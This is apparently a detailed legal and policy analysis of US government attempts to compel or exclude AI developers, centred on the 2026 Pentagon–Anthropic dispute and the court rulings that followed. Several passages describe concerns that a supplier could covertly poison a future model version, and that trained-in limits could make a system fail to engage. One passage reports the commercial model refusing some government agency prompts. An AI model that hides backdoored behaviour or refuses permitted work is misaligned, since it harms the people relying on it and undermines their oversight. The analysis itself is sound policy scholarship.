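In September 2024, Commerce proposed turning the survey into a regular reporting duty. Its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data centre. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if all 15 reported.

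Suppose a developer planned to start a large training run on 1 September 2025. The rule would have worked like this:

1. By 15 April the developer emails Commerce, because each quarterly notice covers plans for the next six months.
2. Commerce sends questions, and the developer has 30 days to answer. If the questions arrive on 1 May, the answers are due on 31 May.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the developer gets 14 days to correct them. It gets seven days for any follow-up questions, and can ask for more time.
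4. Training starts on 1 September, whatever officials think of the answers.
5. The developer keeps filing each quarter. Once it has nothing new to report, it must confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it can stop.

A company that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Commerce promised to keep the answers confidential under section 705, which forbids disclosure unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. That rule restricts publication but does not protect the answers from hackers, and Commerce asked for advice on how to store such sensitive data.

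The Commerce Department justified the reporting requirement as a study of what industry could supply. It argued that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the more powerful models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build these models, how reliable the models were and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to be ready to ensure that the models were "available to the defense industrial base". So officials already regarded access to frontier models as a defence need in 2024, although they were only asking companies for information.

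This reasoning answers Chilson's first two objections fairly well. Section 705 covers industry studies, and a study doesn't have to respond to a shortage or increase production. Mace's point about war is also weak, because Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence over the years, as Nicastro (2024) told another House committee that same month.

The third objection is stronger. An ordinary industrial survey covers topics such as employment, suppliers, finances and research. Commerce wanted safety-test results every quarter, with no end date for a company that kept building large models. This looks more like continuous supervision than a study. Tests of cyber capability fit the Act easily, since national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. It is harder to explain why a supply study should cover whether a model can copy itself. Commerce said the defence industry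 had to prepare for enemies who might misuse the models. The law firm Covington & Burling noted that the emphasis on national security may have been practical, because the survey power came from the Act.

The reply is convincing for questions about who can build these models and how well developers guard them, but weaker for questions about general public safety. Critics could also fairly object that the same reasoning might extend to most advanced industries, since most have some military use. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to consider reforms before renewing such broad powers.

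### What survived January 2025

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended Commerce's instruction to collect the reports, and Commerce appears never to have finalized the proposed rule. The evidence that it didn't is indirect. The proposal would have added the order to the legal authorities listed at the start of Commerce's survey regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't include the order in the list of authorities it gives companies in a current survey.

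No regular reporting duty for AI developers therefore seems to have survived, but the power behind it remains. The bureau still uses section 705 to make companies in other industries answer its surveys, and it still lists the older executive order that delegated the power to Commerce. The department could probably send AI developers a new questionnaire without a new statute or presidential order. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary cooperation, including in its 2026 order on frontier models.

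### Compliance without a court test

Developers appear to have answered the survey. In October 2024, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* reported that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. A month earlier, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* had reported that major developers and computing providers had sent initial responses. Neither document named the companies or said that every recipient had replied.

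The companies' reports are not public. Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, requested those of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic under the Freedom of Information Act. The public file of his request contains a reply from a Commerce Department agency but no company reports, so outsiders cannot check how complete or candid the reports were.

Compliance was also easy. According to Commerce, few if any models then in use reached the reporting threshold, and several leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Their willingness to fill in a confidential questionnaire is weak evidence that they would accept an order to hand over a model.

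No court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 covered the reporting duty. The attorneys general sent a letter, and the companies that could most easily have sued chose to comply. A final rule would have given opponents a clearer target, but Trump rescinded the order before the proposed rule was finalised. A challenge might have had a reasonable chance by then. In a discussion of wartime mobilisation, NDU Press (2025) noted that the government's position under the Act could be weakened by the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and by the end of the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

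The 2023 order gave later administrations a narrow precedent for applying the Act to AI. Rozenshtein cautions in Lawfare that this precedent doesn't make every demand lawful. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, it was probably invoking Title I to compel supply, which he calls "an enormous escalation" from Biden's requests for information.

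## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, February 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over Claude, the company's main model, which US intelligence and defence agencies had used since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, in March 2025, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

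Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed. It had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

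In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's new internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, which made a compromise harder.

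Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exceptions on different grounds in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026; "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). He argued that the law had not caught up with AI-enabled surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, and said that the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. A better model could therefore remove much of his objection to autonomous weapons,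 but it would make his objection to surveillance more serious.

### From the meeting to the deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February, with the Pentagon's top lawyer and several other senior officials in the room. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

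Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. A senior defence official described a more drastic version of the second threat to Axios, saying Anthropic would have to adapt the model itself to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. The Act might support only one of these two demands.

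Hegseth also brought up the American raid to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, in which the military had used Claude. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had questioned this use in a conversation with Palantir, the software company through which the military accessed the model. Amodei denied it. The court later found it undisputed that he had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Still, the episode helps explain why officials worried that a supplier might later object to how the military used its product.

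The Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language overnight, before Amodei's statement of 26 February. Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress" and included legal wording that would let the military disregard the two limits at will (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). Amodei publicly refused the terms and offered to help the military move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, responded by calling Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex".

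By then the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had stopped mentioning the Act. His post that Thursday threatened only to end the partnership and designate the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic CEO says AI company 'cannot in good conscience accede'* (2026). But the threat to use the Act had not clearly gone away. Shortly after noon in Washington on deadline day, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) still treated the Act as the main issue.

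At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation.

The evidence indicates that the administration threatened to use the Act but never did. Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote on 2 March 2026, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, that the administration had apparently dropped the idea. Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited any statute in his announcement, according to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of 26 March. Anthropic sued over three measures, none of which was an order under the Act. In August, the court wrote only that Hegseth had "proposed" applying the Act.

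Both announcements included some compulsion. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. But compulsion was unnecessary, because Amodei had already offered to keep Claude available during a transition.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, decide what the military may lawfully do. Congress writes the laws, courts interpret them, and officers answer to a chain of command that ends with an elected President. A contract clause that forbids a lawful operation gives an unelected AI developer power without that accountability. A senior Pentagon official argued that the military was responsible for using the tools legally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic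 to let the military use the company’s AI tech*. A legal analysis published by Mondaq criticises the ultimatum but takes this argument seriously, along with the fear that China will not accept similar limits.

Officials also worried that a supplier might object halfway through an operation that a commander had planned around its model. Endrias and Rozenshtein concede that a vendor with the right to restrict uses during operations creates a single point of failure, whatever its intentions. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer under attack would have to ask a company for permission.

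Parnell said that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two exceptions would have restricted the military very little, and its objection was to letting any company set limits. But the two sides may not have meant the same thing by "surveillance". Amodei's example was the government buying data, which is already legal, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't rule it out.

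The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, and both Anthropic and the court accepted that it could do so. The argument is a weaker reason to force a sale, because the elected government includes Congress, and the legal dispute is about whether Congress has given the President the power to override a supplier's terms.

### Supplying Claude sooner

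An order that only put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers would have been the easiest to defend, because the priority power in Title I would have been enough. Rozenshtein notes that this power was not at issue in the dispute.

Anthropic would have had few good arguments against such an order. One defence consultant told Axios that the company could argue that the Act speeds up delivery of commercially available products, whereas Claude Gov was custom software for sensitive government work. But the test under Commerce's rules is whether a supplier provides the item, and Anthropic had been providing Claude Gov for almost a year. The argument would be stronger against an order for a new version.

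The order would also have been pointless, because the Pentagon already had Claude and a rating only speeds up delivery. The Pentagon would have received the same model with the same two exceptions.

### Supplying it without the usage policy

Rozenshtein thinks this was the most likely demand. The government could argue that Claude without the usage policy is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, and rely on the broad wording of the allocation power. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that Claude without them is a product it doesn't offer to anyone.

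Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government. He reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side was certain to win. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, was much more sceptical of the government's case. He told Grantham-Philips (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*) that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe. He expected the government to lose in court because the demand seemed "very out of bounds under the text of the law".

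A supplier may refuse a rated order from a buyer who rejects its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic's conduct gives both sides an argument about whether its terms qualify. The company had rewritten its usage policy for the military and then offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions, so the government could argue that its terms were always negotiable. But the two disputed exceptions had been in the military policy from the start, which makes them the strongest candidates for regularly established terms.

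The allocation route is weaker than the statute's wording suggests, because Commerce's rules make allocation a last resort for when priority orders aren't enough, and the Pentagon wasn't short of Claude. Government lawyers could reply that a service the military can't use as it needs to doesn't count as supply, but that would stretch a rule about quantities to cover contract terms. Dodge's prediction therefore has more support than the brief reasons he gave for it.

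Hegseth would also have needed the Commerce Department's help to allocate the service and to remove Anthropic's grounds for refusal. The President could have directed Commerce to cooperate, but that would have made it harder to present the order as routine purchasing.

An order removing the usage policy for the military might have changed less than either side implied. The court found that the policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The order would have lifted the military's contractual limits but would not have given it any capability that Claude Gov lacked.

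### Switching off filters

Rozenshtein distinguishes contract terms from retraining. Filters fall between the two because they run alongside a model and check its inputs and outputs. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Switching them off changes what a user can get from the service but does not change the model's weights.

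The government could argue that removing the filters is a change of settings, so the order would still be for an existing product. Anthropic could reply that unfiltered access is a separate service with separate risks, and that it may refuse to provide a service it doesn't already offer. That reply works only if no customer has the unfiltered version.

Anthropic could hardly claim that it had never supplied a model without active filters, because Claude Gov's only monitoring tool couldn't block anything. The tool only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. A demand to switch off Claude Gov's filters would therefore have had almost nothing to apply to.

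The same demand would matter much more for the commercial version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that this version refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the CDC to enable the uses it needed. If Anthropic had declined, the government would have had a fairly good case for a rated order, because the company was already providing a less filtered service to another part of the government. The case is weaker for a model that has never run without filters outside the company.

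### Retraining the model

The remaining safeguard is training, when a developer shapes which requests the model will carry out and how it responds to pressure. Nolan reported that Anthropic had built its two limits into the Claude models as well as its contracts. If so, cancelling the policy might not have been enough, and the Pentagon might have wanted a model trained to accept the tasks those limits prohibited.

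The statute gives the government some support for demanding a retrained model. Retraining could count as developing a critical technology item, which the Act treats as a service. The view that a company must accept any contract it is capable of performing would also help the government, since Anthropic can clearly train models. Government lawyers could add that Anthropic had already tailored Claude for national-security customers, so the government was asking for more of a service the company sold.

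Anthropic would answer that the Pentagon was ordering a product that did not exist, and the facts in the court record favour that answer. Developers can't update Claude like ordinary software, so Anthropic would have to train a new model to replace it. The legal analysis on Mondaq goes further, arguing that a model without Claude's existing training is a fundamentally different system whose behaviour in dangerous situations nobody could predict.

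Rozenshtein agrees that a retrained model looks much more like a new product than a model with different contract terms does. He also expects the major questions doctrine to count against the government here. Dodge reaches the same conclusion about retraining, so the two analysts differ only over the usage policy.

A court order would not have solved the practical problems. A new model takes time to train, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before putting it into service. The order would also have bound Anthropic but not its engineers, who could have resigned. The risk of resignations was real in a week when more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's main rivals, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

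### Would forced retraining be compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. Rozenshtein suggests that a developer may make editorial choices when it trains a model, somewhat as a newspaper does in deciding what to print. If so, an order to train Claude to help with mass surveillance would force Anthropic to express values it opposes. He calls the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes.

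To argue that training is expressive, Anthropic could point to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company trains the model to follow. Michael may have helped this argument when he attacked the document as an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws", because it is harder for an official to claim that training expresses nothing after saying that a company uses it to impose its views.

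The government could respond that it wanted a tool for a classified network. Soldiers asking Claude to sort intelligence reports would not mistake its answers for Anthropic's political opinions, and the company would remain free to condemn the order in public. This response seems good for a model that selects targets, because the training affects what a machine does more than what anyone says, but it is less convincing for a model that explains, advises and refuses in words.

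The speech argument gives little protection against the other demands, because faster delivery expresses nothing and a usage policy is mostly a promise about conduct. Anthropic later won a First Amendment claim, but that claim concerned punishment for its public statements and did not settle whether training is protected speech.

### Steel mills and iPhones

The leading case on a President's power to take control of private industry also arose from the Korean War. In 1952 President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because such an order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and his rested on neither. The case also established that courts can stop officials from carrying out an unlawful presidential order.

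*Youngstown* would have been less useful to Anthropic than it appears. Truman did not rely on the Defense Production Act, although it was already in force, whereas Hegseth was threatening to use it. A court would therefore have had to decide what the Act permits before it considered any question about the President's own powers.

The *Youngstown* argument can be narrow. When Anthropic used it against Trump's ban on its products, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim but upheld most of the others. Under Supreme Court precedent, claiming that a President exceeded a statute is not enough, and Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority. *Youngstown* would matter again if a court found that the Act did not cover an order and the government relied instead on the President's role as commander-in-chief, as Truman did when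 he lost.

The dispute between Apple and the FBI is closer to the demand for retraining. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders needed to support their work. In the best-known case, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, but the FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case. A magistrate judge in New York refused another request, saying that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". No higher court settled whether the government can force a company to write code.

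Rozenshtein stresses that the government would have started from a stronger position against Anthropic because the Defense Production Act expressly lets the President compel companies, while the All Writs Act fills gaps in procedure. He still thinks judges might refuse to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product. The New York ruling offers only limited support for that view, because the judge was mainly concerned that Congress had withheld the power, and Congress has granted at least part of it in the Defense Production Act.

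### Can a company be both essential and a security risk?

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. Many commentators agreed, and so did the judge, Rita Lin, whom Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* quotes on the "contradiction".

The charge that the threats logically contradict each other is too strong. Hegseth presented them as alternatives, and a military's dependence on a product can make the product valuable while also making an unreliable supplier more dangerous. A country that bought all its ammunition from one unpredictable factory might sensibly consider either taking control of the factory's output or finding another source.

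The argument is stronger as evidence about the government's reasons. The designation statute lets the Secretary exclude a supplier only if he finds that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Endrias and Rozenshtein ask how he could find this days after threatening to compel the company to keep supplying. Officials also contradicted each other about whether they needed Claude. One told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now", Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Trump announced on Friday that "we don't need it".

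None of this would have been much of a defence against an order under the Act alone. If Hegseth had used the Act and dropped the designation, the inconsistency would have disappeared, and the government would have had to show only that the order was necessary or appropriate for national defence. His remark about other vendors would still have been awkward, because it suggests that the Pentagon could have met its needs without compelling any company.

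Hegseth may not have needed a winning legal case. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without any order, and most of Anthropic's competitors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for at least some of their work. But the military's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some bargaining power, and Anthropic did not make the concession.

### Responses from Congress

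Senators criticised the ultimatum for different reasons. Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, objected to the use of the Act itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said Congress had passed the Act to mobilise the country's resources for national security, not to help officials "extort American companies". The senators warned that using it against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support.

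Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina who was not seeking re-election, mainly disliked the Pentagon's methods. He called its conduct unprofessional and said officials should have listened to Anthropic's concerns in private. He argued that when a company turns down business because it fears the consequences, its customer should find out why. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he was "deeply disturbed" and called for binding rules on the use of AI in national security.

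Rozenshtein shares Warner's concern about the lack of rules. He believes that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been far more willing to sell to the military, and the threat to use the Act would never have arisen. He also finds it ironic that Republicans had called a much milder use of the same Act, Biden's reporting requirement, an overreach.

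The senators had no quick way to stop an order before Friday's deadline, but they had some influence over the Act's future because its main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The administration had threatened to stretch the law in the same year that it needed Congress to renew those powers.

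## The supply-chain-risk designation and what the courts decided

The administration stopped buying Claude and tried to stop the defence industry from buying it too, rather than ordering Anthropic to supply it. It used four measures: a presidential instruction to federal agencies, a ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and two designations under different statutes. These measures applied to different parties and relied on different laws, which is largely why Anthropic won one lawsuit and lost the other.

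### What each measure forbade

In a post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The directive applied to agencies, not private companies, and gave Anthropic no hearing or appeal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on the government's shared AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it. The Treasury removed the models within a week. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used them.

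Defense Secretary Hegseth's post the same day announced a supply-chain-risk designation and barred any contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would stop a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The court called this a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a company through the firms that trade with it. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban. They asked the judge to assume that Hegseth hadn't meant what he wrote, but he never withdrew the order.

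The first designation came under 10 U.S.C. 3252. Congress passed that law in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry left military networks open to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The risk has to be that "an adversary" may sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The law gives the Secretary no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business. He doesn't have to give the supplier a hearing first, but he must take several steps inside the government:

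- Consult procurement officials and, under the Pentagon's own regulations, get a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.
- Determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
- Notify committees of Congress and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work.

Hegseth made the second designation the same day, 3 March, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That section, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lets any executive agency exclude suppliers that sell directly or through another contractor. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports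 that Hegseth's determination covered only the Pentagon's contracts.

Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier has 60 days from notice to challenge a FASCSA exclusion by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 provides no such route. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in Washington against the FASCSA designation and one in California against everything else.

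### California: unlawful retaliation

Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March while the case continued. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). The General Services Administration put Anthropic back on its platform and its list of approved vendors, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a paper written for Congress. Little changed at the Pentagon, whose chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. His claim had some basis because the FASCSA designation was outside Lin's case.

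Her final ruling came on 27 August. The main free-speech issue was whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Government lawyers argued that it would, since a supplier that rejects an essential term poses the same risk whether or not it talks to reporters. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had the only analysis behind the designation, a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

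The government's past dealings with Anthropic also weakened its case. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The government said that continued negotiations showed it wasn't punishing speech. Lin thought they showed that officials were willing to make a deal once they had punished the company in public. Her reading seems better, because an official who feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to rush into a new contract with it.

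The designation failed under section 3252 as well. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with the company, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. The letters to Congress also didn't discuss any less intrusive measure.

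Michael's technical argument changed during the lawsuit. In his memorandum, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied with undisputed evidence that a model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it and that the company can't access it. Within a week Michael had dropped the claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. That concern is harder to dismiss, since tests can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon also tests each new version and decides when to install it.

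The misunderstanding also mattered for due process, because Anthropic could have cleared it up if anyone had asked before the designation. Lin found no emergency that excused the lack of notice. She cancelled the section 3252 designation and the secondary boycott and permanently barred their enforcement. She also held that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury, State and Homeland Security, had acted without legal authority when they ended their use of Claude.

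### Washington: a reasonable worry about reliability

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 17 April, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rescind the designation (MLex, *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered the designation (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

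On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied mainly on how Anthropic trains its models. Because the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", he wrote, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This is the government's best argument, because a commander whose system refuses an order faces the same problem whether or not the developer meant harm.

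Two of the majority's examples are weaker. The first was a model that had refused government users' requests. This was apparently the problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial version of Claude and got Anthropic's help in fixing it. The second was a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred a military operation overseas, but Michael's own memorandum describes a questioned use during active operations as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms.

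The statutory question was whether FASCSA requires bad intent. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously" add an unwanted function, take data from it, "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the last phrase must mean hostile manipulation, and the majority disagreed, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The wording gives the majority some support, because "maliciously" is attached to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. It also gives Anthropic some support, because "otherwise" ties the last item to the earlier ones, which look like hostile acts.

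Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. The majority's reading is broad, since every software supplier can change what it sells. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company becomes a supply-chain risk by warning that it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

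### Where the rulings conflict

The two rulings are compatible in their readings of the statutes. Steptoe notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It held that FASCSA has no such requirement.

The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for its treatment, while the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" and blamed the failed contract talks. The courts may have differed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin's case included the two angry posts and a boycott that reached well beyond military systems. But she also found the section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth made it on the same day as the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld.

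They also disagreed about urgency. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of a prior hearing partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and it said the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly. Anthropic (2026) told the court it received the written determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expected this one to succeed because the court had reversed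 pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when he wrote on 20 November.

The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September decision, reports no further action in California since the permanent injunction.

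### Who may use Claude

The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of the Pentagon, though not out of the rest of the government.

| User | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | They may use Claude, but nobody can make them buy it. |
| The Pentagon | It may keep Claude out of its systems and enforce its order to remove it. |
| Contractors, on Pentagon work | If the contract contains the FASCSA clauses, they may have to find and report Anthropic products, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. |
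| Contractors, on other work | They may use Claude for other agencies and for private customers. |

The line between Pentagon work and other work is not always clear. A contractor might use Claude to write code for a missile system, draft the invoice for it, or run the company's payroll. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said in the California case that a contractor with an ordinary licence could use Claude even to write software for a national security system. But that statement concerned the section 3252 designation, which no longer exists, so a contractor can't safely rely on it under FASCSA. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the treatment of administrative work to vary by case.

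### Contractors' caution and Anthropic's other business

Many companies reacted before they knew what the law required. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company or fears of being associated with it, according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Harris and Cho cite early reports that some defence contractors stopped using Claude while others waited.

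Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But its total annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to more than $47 billion in May, according to Harris and Cho, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the two posts. Lin gave the growth little weight, because by then her injunction was protecting the company. That is fair for the boycott, which operated for only about a month. But the FASCSA designation was in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

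### Exclusion compared with compulsion

Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A formal exclusion goes further than declining to buy because it also covers subcontractors and publicly marks the supplier as dangerous.

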